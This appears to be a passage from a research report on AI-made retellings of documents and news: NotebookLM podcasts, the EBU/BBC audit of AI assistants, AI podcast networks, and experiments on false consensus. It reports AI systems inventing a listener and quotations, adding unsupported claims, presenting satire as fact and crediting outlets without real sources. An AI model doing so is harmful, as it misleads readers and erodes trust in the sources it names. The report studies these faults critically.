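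Rettberg's other documents came from settings unlike that of the hosts, who sound like educated, middle-class Americans. One was a set of public papers, in Norwegian, for a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, where Rettberg works. Although the papers were public, a host introduced the university as "name of university, redacted to protect privacy". The hosts described applicants to a master's programme as coming from "here in the US and internationally". They also compared the university's income to a pie chart with a big slice for tuition fees, a smaller one for government funding and slivers for donations and grants. Public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their income from the state. The budget in the podcast would be plausible for many American universities, so a listener without the papers would have no reason to doubt it.

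In a podcast about a Norwegian joke, the hosts invented a source for it. They introduced it with "One of our listeners sent in this joke", but the show had no listeners, and Rettberg had uploaded the text. The joke depends on a word that can mean either "mouse" or "vagina", but the hosts missed the pun and explained the joke as a story about the danger of wishes. In a podcast on an African American English blog post about rap, the hosts changed direct quotations into standard American English.

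In the podcast about a chemistry textbook from 1817, the hosts gave the date immediately and emphasised it. But they were enthusiastic about everything in the book and moved between topics without much logic. Rettberg found that the hosts in all the podcasts raised some questions about the texts but never criticised or disputed a claim. That makes them poor guides to any document whose writer has a stake in the findings, such as a company's report on its own product.

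NotebookLM introduced all of these distortions. *Columbia Journalism Review* tried the tool in 2024 and wrote that NotebookLM's output is based only on the documents a user uploads. Rettberg's podcasts, including the one that mentioned ChatGPT, contradict this. But Rettberg chose documents likely to cause problems, so the tests don't show how often a typical user would encounter such errors.

### Researchers listening to their own subject

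Planetary scientists Ian Flynn and Sean Peters (not the Peters of the study on overgeneralisation in AI summaries) made Audio Overviews of three papers on Martian volcanoes: a five-page letter, a 29-page research article and a 23-page review. Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* summarises their results for the University of Pittsburgh, where Flynn works. All three podcasts contained errors, always near the end. In the first, the hosts went from the identification of a volcanic feature to the presence of liquid water and the possibility of life on Mars, neither of which was in the paper. Other errors were subtler, and Flynn and Peters thought non-experts could easily miss them.

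Rettberg's work suggests one explanation for where the errors occur. The hosts almost always finish by asking listeners what they think or urging them to stay curious, and a script that has to end on a big thought is likely to go beyond the source. Alternatively, small departures from the source may accumulate over the conversation. Dutta and colleagues scored every turn, so their data could help to separate these explanations, but they report only averages for whole scripts.

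Philip Moons of the University of Leuven and colleagues made Audio Overviews, which are AI-generated podcasts, of ten articles from the *European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing*. They sent each podcast to an author of the article without mentioning AI. The authors filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Most found the podcasts reliable and easy to understand, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2025), which publishes the journal. The authors also noticed inaccuracies, missing context and words such as "groundbreaking" for ordinary findings. In one case, the hosts confused the management of heart failure with its diagnosis, according to *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication* in Optics and Photonics News.

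The hosts never introduced themselves, which led some authors to question their credibility. The authors wanted any published episode to disclose the use of AI, acknowledge the researchers and refer to the original article.

The two accounts present the same result in opposite ways. The researchers asked ten authors whether they would be surprised to learn that AI had made the podcast, and five said yes. The society's press release says the results were "so good" that half of the authors thought the podcasters were human. Optics and Photonics News says "only half" were surprised. Both report the number correctly, but the question measured surprise, not whether the authors had thought the podcasters were human, and it told them that AI had made the podcast. The press release mentions that Moons edits the journal, which has an interest in a cheap way to publicise its articles.

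Pharmacy students were less satisfied in a larger study, *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts* (Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). The 230 students heard a short Audio Overview of a clinical trial they had just studied and presented in class. While 73% called it accurate and only 4% inaccurate, 32% of those who addressed the point found it misleading, and 77% said it left out something important. A podcast with few false statements can evidently still give a wrong impression, usually because it leaves out conditions.

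The share of students who found the podcast misleading ranged from 20% for a trial of a food supplement to 48% for a trial comparing painkillers with antibiotics. The second was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is not much worse than another. That design is hard to explain in a few minutes. But Shoulders and colleagues cannot say what caused the difference, and the students may have judged the podcasts partly by what they already knew about the right treatment. The 230 opinions concern only three podcasts. It is also unclear which version of the tool made the podcasts, because the paper dates the exercise to August 2024, a month before Google launched Audio Overview.

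Podcasts can include references if their makers ask for evidence. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues (2026) made two Japanese episodes from articles on medical teaching and prompted the AI hosts to answer from the papers. Six physicians rated both episodes, and all twelve ratings for citing references were 2 or 3 out of 3. The episodes did worse at explaining how the material had been edited and reviewed, with eleven of the twelve ratings at 0 or 1. The physicians suggested putting this information in the audio's description.

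### The journalists' trials

In the cases so far, the machine distorted the source by itself. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested what happens when a person wants it distorted. Columbia Journalism Review's *Plotting with Podcasts* (2024) describes four podcasts about Donald Trump's nomination of Matt Gaetz as attorney general in November 2024:

| Articles uploaded | Instructions | Resulting podcast |
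|---|---|---|
| Seven mainstream outlets | None | Followed the coverage, including the investigations into Gaetz |
| Five conservative outlets | None | More favourable, and often named outlets such as Breitbart |
| Seven mainstream outlets | Be very positive, omit sex scandals, name all sources | More favourable than the first, with the outlets named at the start |
| Five conservative outlets | Be very positive, omit sex scandals, name no sources | Most favourable, with no outlet named |

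In the third podcast, a host correctly named ABC, the Associated Press, Reuters and the others as sources of the facts, but the favourable slant came from the prompt, which listeners never learn about. Naming respected outlets made the slant more persuasive. A full provenance record would have to include the prompt as well as the documents. Google's tool lets users look up the prompt inside the notebook, but someone who hears only the downloaded file can't do this. The Tow Center put the fourth podcast on Spotify within fifteen minutes and labelled it as made for research, although the platform did not require any disclosure of AI.

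In a test that involved no attempt to mislead, Straight Arrow News asked four journalists to judge AI-generated podcasts of their own stories. Gabriela Flores had reported on the New York mayor's approach to two infrastructure projects in Queens. Flores said the podcast explained the first half of the story well, but then focused on one project and took the protesters' side. It called a well-connected area isolated and gave reasons for the mayor's choice that were not in the article. A reporter from 404 Media complained that the hosts took about four minutes to reach the main point and turned a story about misuse of a Vatican mascot into ridicule of the church.

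Jess Craig, the outlet's health reporter, had the opposite experience. Craig chose an article for its nuance, on how parents decide about vaccines, and found that the podcast covered each person interviewed and did not push listeners toward a conclusion. So a podcast can keep an article's attributions. It may help if the article, unlike a system card, tells several people's stories, because those people are then part of the content and hard to leave out of the script.

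### What listeners gain

Nearly all of these researchers also found the podcasts useful. Flynn and Peters praised the plain language and the "fairly accurate and creative analogies". Craig liked a comparison of the immune system to a sleepy security guard whom a vaccine wakes with a siren. Nabavi and Drummond (2024), in *Can AI produce decent podcasts?*, tried the tool on a 28-page paper about water regulation in Iran and got a seven-minute episode that kept the core message. Later attempts were weaker, especially with sources in Persian and Chinese, but the two researchers thought the tool could help scientists whose work the media rarely cover. Among the pharmacy students, 55% said they would use such podcasts again, although most had just noted that something important was missing.

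Some evidence suggests that podcasts help people learn when an expert checks them first. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a British university. In one year, students received weekly podcasts, question-and-answer sheets and study guides for the second half of the course only. The first drafts were "usable but not releasable", so a tutor corrected them and put their own name on the materials. Compared with the year before, average marks in that half rose by 0.73 out of 50, while marks in the other half fell by 1.61. The advantage is therefore 2.34 marks, mostly because marks in the supported half did not fall too. About three quarters of the advantage came from the weakest fifth of students.

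The average depends heavily on a few very low marks from the earlier year. The fall in the number of students below 60%, an important boundary in British degrees, is more robust. The design makes it impossible to separate the effects of the podcasts from those of the quizzes, or the effects of the checking from those of the materials. Students may also have shifted their revision toward the half with more resources. The tutor needed about 30 minutes a week, mostly for checking, which is little for a class of 85.

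Listeners may not do this checking themselves, even when they know that AI made the podcast. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people and gave them different information about its origin. Those who knew that AI had made it reported less need to check its facts.

### What a few episodes can show

A single episode can show that a fault is possible, but not how common it is. Rettberg needed only one invented quotation to show that the tool can invent quotations, and one American budget to show that it can replace a document's facts with more familiar ones. Flynn and Peters found errors in three out of three podcasts, but if only 37% of such podcasts contained errors, a sample of three would still all have them about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Five out of ten authors were surprised, so the true share of similar researchers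 who would be surprised could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

The position of the errors is somewhat stronger evidence. If each podcast had one error, equally likely to fall anywhere, all three would land in the final third only one time in 27. Flores's experience also fits this pattern. But the scientists noticed the pattern after listening, and people can find some pattern in almost any three recordings.

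Authors are best at spotting errors in a podcast about their own work, but they may be flattered by two enthusiastic voices discussing it. Students are more detached but miss more errors. Estimating an error rate to within five percentage points might take nearly 400 podcasts, each checked by someone who knows the source well. Nobody seems to have run a test that large on any subject, or to have published even a small one on system cards or reports on AI risk.

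## Audits and counts of AI services in public use

In the controlled tests, researchers chose the document and the software only had to retell it. In public use, an AI assistant also chooses its own sources, and a publisher can release thousands of AI-made episodes before anyone has heard one. Audits grade a sample of what these services produce, while counts measure how much they produce. People often quote the counts as if they measured the audience.

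### The broadcasters' audit

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of AI assistants on news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers to 30 shared questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trip up the assistants. Then 271 of the broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

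Each journalist judged an answer's accuracy, its sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added loaded wording, and whether it gave enough context. The grades were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind. When smaller faults are included, 81% of answers had a problem.

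| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini wrote a quarter of the answers but 57% of those with a significant sourcing issue (483 of 848). Without Gemini, the share of answers with such an issue falls from 31% to 18%, and the headline figure falls from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22% of answers.

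Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link or with a link to another outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The test may have encouraged this, because the broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only by naming the broadcaster. Few ordinary users type such an instruction, so the rate in everyday use could be lower.

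In other respects, the test favored the assistants. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out many breaking stories, where assistants do worst.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since they were grading companies that use their journalism and were asking regulators to act against those companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one of the four over another, but not from being too harsh on AI in general. But the project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had graded as significant, which should have removed the most unfair complaints.

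The examples show different ways a claim can be separated from its source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented material from a satirical radio segment as fact and linked it to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of it. Gemini also cited a Wikipedia page, which credited "some media outlets" and referenced a paywalled *Le Monde* article. To find out who had made the claim, a reader would have had to go from Gemini's answer to Wikipedia to *Le Monde*, and pay to read the article.

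Copilot's answer to the BBC stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Its answer to Czech Radio presented a politician's praise of NATO as fact. When Deutsche Welle asked Gemini what the chipmaker Nvidia was famous for, half of Gemini's sources were Nvidia's own pages, and the evaluator thought the answer read like a press release.

Assistants also altered quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. Perplexity reworded one quotation and apparently invented another in a "Key Quotes" section it gave the BBC about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

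The assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's first test, which used answers from December 2024. The share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, too large a drop to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The questions and products changed between the rounds. The BBC had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, so the comparison may understate how much the assistants improved.

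### Retellings of the audit, and the missing repeat

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), was the first to overstate the results of its own study. Its headline gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%, but that figure includes answers whose only significant fault was a missing link or thin context, and such answers can be entirely accurate. Further down, the release correctly describes the 45% as the share of answers with "at least one significant issue".

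Other articles changed the smaller figures. The release had described the 20% of answers with major accuracy issues as "including hallucinated details and outdated information". MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reported that 20% "featured hallucinated details and outdated information", as if each answer had both. Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, wrote that 45% of answers contained accuracy issues, more than double the true figure, and that the study had deemed 20% "completely unreliable", a grade it did not use. The article also gave the number of languages as four, then correctly as 14 a few paragraphs later.

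*EBU and BBC study finds AI assistants often misreport news* (Çıtak, 2026) also left out the audit's date, calling it "new research" in April 2026, ten months after the broadcasters had collected the answers. The figures were already becoming outdated when the audit was published, because OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT by mid-October 2025, a few days before publication.

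The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results at a United Nations side event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That article names the study and its month of publication, so readers can see how old the results are.

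The nearest thing to a 2026 update is a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, though it had a different purpose. They put 30 questions built on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The broadcasters had left Google's summaries out of their audit because Google often showed none for news questions.

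A day after Huo's cautious "may be better", Abu-Fadel (2026) dropped the "may" in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, though the headline still names NPR. The test did not measure whether the chatbots credited their sources correctly, so its results can't be compared with the 45%. By contrast, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots still present material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

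### Daily News Now

Daily News Now, a podcast network created by Corey Cambridge, publishes continuously, whereas AI assistants produce answers only on request. In early 2026 the investigative site Indicator counted at least 433 shows in the network, which had released more than 350,000 episodes since 23 January. That is roughly 11,000 a day, or about one an hour for every show.

One of the shows, Durham News Today, released an episode about the pole vaulter Gemma Tutton on 31 January, 17 minutes after *The Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper in Durham, North Carolina, published an article about her. The AI host repeated almost all of the article's facts, often in the same order, and some of its phrases. Indicator found almost 30 more episodes that seemed to borrow heavily from the *Chronicle*, typically released about 15 minutes after the paper's articles went online.

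The wider check covered more than 100 episodes from seven shows. The episodes often reused the facts, structure and wording of articles from local Fox and NBC stations, the *Toronto Star*, and the technology sites TechCrunch and The Verge, where a lot of news about AI companies first appears.

Cambridge replied that his systems "generate short audio summaries from publicly available reporting", that Indicator's examples were errors and a tiny fraction of the output, and that the network does not present itself as an original newsroom. A hundred episodes are a tiny fraction of 350,000, and Indicator's sample can't give a rate for the whole network. But a delay of about 15 minutes, repeated some 30 times with the same small newspaper, looks more like the system's normal operation than a string of errors, and it fits Cambridge's description of the system.

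The British newspapers in the Cardiff study also filled their pages with other people's text, but they had bought the agency copy, and companies had sent out the press releases hoping someone would use them. Bill Adair, who teaches journalism at Duke University, calls what Daily News Now does plagiarism. He found the Durham show by accident and at first thought a local entrepreneur had made it. Since a journalism professor made that mistake, many listeners probably make it too and never find out.

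### Inception Point AI's output

Inception Point AI became the best-known publisher of AI podcasts, mostly through numbers it supplied itself. Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* reported finding 4,749 of its shows on the hosting platform Spreaker and quoted the company's claims of 3,000 new episodes a week and 10 million downloads since September 2023. The company's chief executive, Jeanine Wright, told *The Hollywood Reporter* in September 2025 that half the people on the planet would soon be AI.

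Later figures came from several places, including Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*, from April 2026, and Gizmodo's *More Than a Third of All New Podcasts Are AI-Generated*, from May:

| Date | Shows | New episodes | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,000 | 3,000 a week | The company, in *The Hollywood Reporter* |
| April 2026 | More than 8,000 | Not given | Podnews's count in a public directory |
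| May 2026 | 10,000 "active" | 877 in 48 hours | Bloomberg, quoted by Gizmodo |
| September 2026 | 300 active | Not given | An interview, reported by Podnews |

The 877 episodes in 48 hours work out at about 3,070 a week, so the company doubled its number of shows without publishing more episodes. The average show had a new episode about every 12 days in 2025 and about every 23 days in May 2026, so the label "active" overstated how often many of them published. McHugh, a podcast scholar, confused episodes with shows and wrote on a blog that there were 3,000 new shows a week. The mistaken figure did not look absurd, because the company did add 325 shows in a single day that April.

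The last row of the table comes from Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026), an account of Wright's interview on the podcast *Lead Balloon*. Wright said that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention". Podnews went further, writing that the thousands of podcasts "could just have been a publicity stunt". Wright answered that "the catalog itself was never a stunt". The network no longer tries to make money from its 300 remaining shows, and the company now calls itself Liquid Studios.

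Wright is right that the shows existed, since other people had counted them. The admission matters more for the press coverage, which had repeated a company's boasts about its scale and the future of humanity, usually naming the company. Where it did, readers could see who was making the claims, but not that attention was part of the purpose.

Checks on the content gave mixed results. In *New podcasts from AI now outnumber new podcasts from humans* (Cridland and Sethi, 2026), Podnews editor James Cridland described fact-checking a whole episode on vaccination by one of the company's AI hosts and finding every statement correct. But a Spanish-language episode on the life of the writer Julio Cortázar was interrupted by a question from the software, in English, about which Cortázar to cover. Nobody had listened to that episode or read its transcript before its release. Cridland objected to this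 lack of care, but he praised another company whose staff edit their AI-voiced shows.

### The share of new podcasts

In May 2026 many outlets reported that 39% of new podcasts were AI-generated. The figure came from the Podcast Index, an open directory of 4.7 million shows. Its New Feeds Report lists the feeds added in the last 24 hours (a feed is the file through which one show distributes its episodes) and uses AI to sort them into categories such as "likely legitimate" and "possible AI generated". Bloomberg used about nine days of this data. Techyes' *All the latest in AI ‘music’* quotes Bloomberg as reporting that 10,871 new feeds had appeared and that approximately 4,243 of them, or 39%, "might have been AI-generated".

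That sentence has a unit (new feeds), a period (nine days) and a hedge ("might have been"). Retellings lost them in different combinations:

- TechRadar's *'Podslop' is a real and growing problem* kept the doubt, with "likely", but applied the figure to new podcasts "now", without the nine days.
- Landymore, in *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop*, gave every number correctly in the text and rounded 39% up to "approaching half" in the headline.
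- Gizmodo shortened the nine days to "the last day" and wrote that the podcasts "were found to be" AI-generated.
- The Donut's *Over a third of new podcast episodes are now AI generated* (2026) replaced feeds with episodes.

The language model Gemini did better than most of these in PulseAugur's *Nearly 40% of new podcasts are AI-generated content, data shows*, a summary of one Mastodon post that quoted an article about Bloomberg's report. The summary includes both counts, the nine days, the words "may be", and the names of Bloomberg and the Podcast Index. Only the headline states the possibility as fact. The post was evidently a good source, unlike the Mastodon complaint behind PulseAugur's item on NotebookLM.

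Counting feeds instead of episodes can change which publishers stand out. Daily News Now released roughly 25 times as many episodes a week as Inception Point AI, but a count of new feeds would almost entirely miss it, because each of its 433 feeds would count only once, on the day it joined the directory.

Losing the period matters too, because the daily share swings widely. Other readings of the same report come from radioinfo's *AI podcasts fakes or future* (2026) and *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* (2026):

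| Period | New feeds | Possibly AI-generated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, mid-April 2026 | Not given | 45.7% | Podnews |
| 24 hours, later the same week | Not given | 30% | Cridland and Sethi |
| 29–30 April | 1,387 | 16.7% | *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* |
| 24 hours to 30 April | 2,159 | 24.4% | radioinfo |
| Nine days, spring 2026 | 10,871 | 39% | Bloomberg |
| 24 hours, May 2026 | About 1,370 | 35.4% | Gizmodo |

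The 45.7% reading became famous because it exceeded the share of that day's new feeds that looked legitimate, which was 44.6%. McHugh called this a milestone, writing that AI podcasts had outnumbered human ones in the Podcast Index "for the first time". The gap was about one percentage point on one day, among new shows only. Cridland and Sethi titled their episode in the present tense, although Cridland said in it that the share had already fallen to 30%.

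A single company caused much of the swing. On the day of Gizmodo's reading, Inception Point AI supplied 23.6% of all new feeds. If the software flagged all of them, the company accounted for two thirds of the AI total, and the AI share of all other new feeds was about 15%. The company has since cut its catalogue to 300 active shows, so the spring figures are unlikely to reflect the present. Other producers may replace its output. In November, Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) reported more than 20 shows on the servers of Meta's new AI assistant, which can research, voice and host a podcast by itself.

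Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the sorting software, but moderate errors would not change the estimate much. If it caught nine in ten AI shows and wrongly flagged one in ten genuine shows, a measured share of 39% would mean a true share of about 36%. The software can't determine how much human work went into a flagged show, which was the difference Cridland cared about.

Measurements of written text use different units, so they can't be ranked against one another or against the podcast figure. The Pangram audit of American newspapers counted articles. The study of corporate press releases estimated that up to 24% of the text came from language models by late 2024. 404 Media's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* concerns whole sites. The press release estimate is the most relevant to news about AI, which relies heavily on company announcements.

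### Who is listening

Publishers can profit from a large supply of AI-generated podcasts even if few people listen to each one. Cridland estimates that an episode with 2,000 listeners might earn five dollars in automatic advertising and cost one dollar to make. Some hosting platforms let shows carry such advertising with almost no audience, and Quartz describes a podcast about cranberries that can make a profit with a handful of listeners. The advertisements often play first, so the publisher gets paid even if the listener stops as soon as the AI voice begins.

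Download figures exaggerate the audience further. Inception Point AI's 10 million downloads average about 2,100 for each of the 4,749 shows that Indicator found, over the whole life of the network. Some of those downloads come from bots, and Apple's app automatically downloads several episodes for one listener. Daily News Now claims "millions of listeners monthly", which Indicator could not verify. Some AI-made shows have succeeded, though, such as *The Epstein Files*, which Gizmodo mentions and which reached the podcast charts in 2025.

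Surveys suggest resistance to AI podcast hosts, though less than the headlines imply. In November 2026 the podcast industry's trade association published Sounds Profitable's *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026), whose full headline adds that most of these consumers reject AI-generated hosts. The survey covered 5,473 American adults, including people who have never heard a podcast, and found that 51% considered AI hosts unacceptable and 22% acceptable. Among monthly podcast consumers, 29% accepted AI hosts, and the association did not report how many objected. Even among all adults, a majority is doubtful because the margin of error is just over one point.

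Assistants probably reach more people with news than these podcasts do. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, as quoted by Advanced Television, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news in 2026, up from 7% the year before. In a 2025 BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

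The other three are attributed only by the name in the sentence. Gemini's "according to CBC News", with no CBC article behind it, is therefore a worse fault than a broken link. It may also reduce trust in CBC, since 42% of adults in the BBC's survey said errors in an AI summary would lower their trust in the original news source.

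## Experiments on readers: when many reports come from one source

An accurate retelling can still mislead people if it leaves out its source. Someone who reads in five places that a new AI model can break into company networks has much more reason to believe it if five laboratories tested the model than if five outlets repeated the developer's announcement. The wording may be identical in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart without the sources.

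### What five copies are worth

Probability theory shows how much this matters. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds held beforehand, called the prior odds, by the ratio of each independent report:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

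Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second independent report raises the probability to 50%, a third to 75%, a fourth to 90% and a fifth to 96%. But if the other four outlets copied the first, their reports would have followed it whether or not the claim was true, so the reader should stay at 25%.

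A retelling does add evidence if the reteller checks the claim. Suppose four journalists would always repeat a true claim, but each has a 20% chance of finding out that a false one is false and dropping it. Each repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the four together raise the probability that the claim is true from 25% to 45%, still far short of 96%.

Readers often don't know whether reports are copies, and even a slight suspicion should change their conclusion a lot. Suppose a source would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, again a ratio of 3. Five independent sources would all report a true claim only 8% of the time, whereas five copies always agree, so complete agreement is a sign of copying. A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of the five outlets sharing one source, and who then found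 the claim in all five, should give the claim a probability of 42%. With a 50% chance of a shared source, the figure is 27%.

### True and false consensus

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people give less weight to reports that repeat the same source. They had 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Each article cited one expert, whose name was blue and underlined like a link. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts. Another group read the same four articles, but all cited the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

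The researchers ran variations of this experiment, each with 240 new people. The table shows how many points higher the average rating was than that of people who had read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source, four articles |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
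| Japan's economy, only people who had said that different sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| A bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, a single source cited four times had nearly as much effect on readers as four sources. People could pick the names out of a list at well above chance, so they had not overlooked them. Every student essay in favour of the tax policy used the same six facts, so extra arguments cannot explain why four articles had more effect than one.

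Some people probably did discount the copies a little. In the third experiment, after the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, people who had read about one expert were less confident than those who had read about four, and a repeat of the experiment found the same. In the fourth, the researchers asked participants beforehand which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose a single source. Among those who chose different sources, confidence in the two kinds of agreement differed by 6 points, although the abstract describes them as "equally confident" in both. With only 79 people in that comparison, the true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 15.

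In the bear experiment, however, several articles that all relied on one student's report of a bear on campus made readers hardly more confident than a single article did. The abstract describes only the four experiments in which people were fooled, so a summary of the abstract, whether by a person or a machine, will leave out the condition under which people judge correctly.

The difference may arise because each student either saw the bear or did not, while four economists have probably studied the same statistics. Agreement among four economists is then weaker evidence than agreement among four witnesses, and readers could reasonably treat it as little better than one economist's opinion. This could explain why different experts gained so little over a repeated one, but not why the repeated expert gained 13 points over the same expert cited once. Yousif and colleagues suggest that readers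 may have taken the repeated citations as a sign that the expert was unusually good. That inference would be sensible if the journalists had chosen independently and knew the field, but it is harder to defend for student essays.

Groups of AI agents can make the same mistake. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents that shared one feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

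### Later experiments disagree

Follow-up studies have found the same mistake, but not in everyone or under all conditions. *Social influence and informational independence* (2020), a preregistered study of 200 people, found no sign that dependence between sources affected participants' judgments. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 Americans judged 60 real claims after reading social media posts about them. Almost all moved towards the majority view, and most did so regardless of whether the people posting had shared their sources. Only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement, according to a later review of that study.

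People do better when experimenters make the independence of the sources obvious, according to *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022). The psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai reached a similar conclusion and told Open Forum, in *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. An AI summary of a few sentences seldom has room for that explanation.

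The number of copies also matters. Most earlier experiments used only three or four agreeing reports, but Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) used ten in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*. Participants read invented social media posts from news outlets about genetically modified crops. They saw one post for the crops and one against, then three rounds of three posts in favour, and rated their confidence after each round. Some saw a different expert in every post, while others saw the same expert throughout.

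After the first round, confidence had risen by a similar amount in both groups. In later rounds it kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one, who kept the confidence they had gained from the first few posts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, produced the same pattern.

These results may overstate how well ordinary readers handle repeated reports. The researchers excluded 35 of the 313 people they had recruited, mostly for failing memory checks. In the group with one expert, they dropped anyone who picked more than two names from a list of experts, since those people had not noticed the repetition. The rule is sensible for a study of how people reason about copies they have noticed, but it removed the people most likely to mistake copies for independent reports in everyday news.

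### Repetition without reasoning

Copies can also persuade readers in a simpler way, because people tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) tested whether the effect depends on whether one source or many repeat the statement. Across three experiments, 718 Americans read real news headlines, some of them three times, and then rated on a six-point scale how true these and some new headlines seemed.

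Repeated headlines scored 3.79 to 3.84 on average, and new ones 3.64 to 3.66. It made no detectable difference whether people had seen the same wording three times or versions from different news outlets, or whether the headline had appeared beside a photograph of one person or of three. The gain is small, equivalent to about three or four points out of 100, and it moved people in the right direction because all the headlines were true.

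A memory test in the second experiment gave the most useful result for judging secondary media. Participants had been told to pay attention to who shared each headline. Minutes later, they estimated on average that 1.9 different people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.1 had shared the headlines that came from three. People who can't remember whether they heard something from one source or several can't discount the copies, even if they know they should.

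Connor Desai and colleagues review research in which the effect of repeating a claim weakened after five to ten repetitions, and other work suggesting that excessive repetition makes people suspect that someone is trying to persuade them.

Repeated reports influence people even when money is at stake, so carelessness alone does not explain the effect. In *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022), participants read messages about a photograph of a dress that some people see as black and blue and others as white and gold. They then estimated how many people saw each combination and earned more for accurate answers. Some messages appeared up to six times. Rereading a message gives no new information about which colours its sender sees, yet repeating one side's messages gave that side more influence over the estimates. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

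### Do these results apply to news about AI?

None of the experiments on consensus and repetition described so far was designed around claims about AI, and none had people read AI-written reports. The closest any came was the study by Connor Desai and colleagues, which used ChatGPT to invent names for its news outlets and two language models to sort participants' comments.

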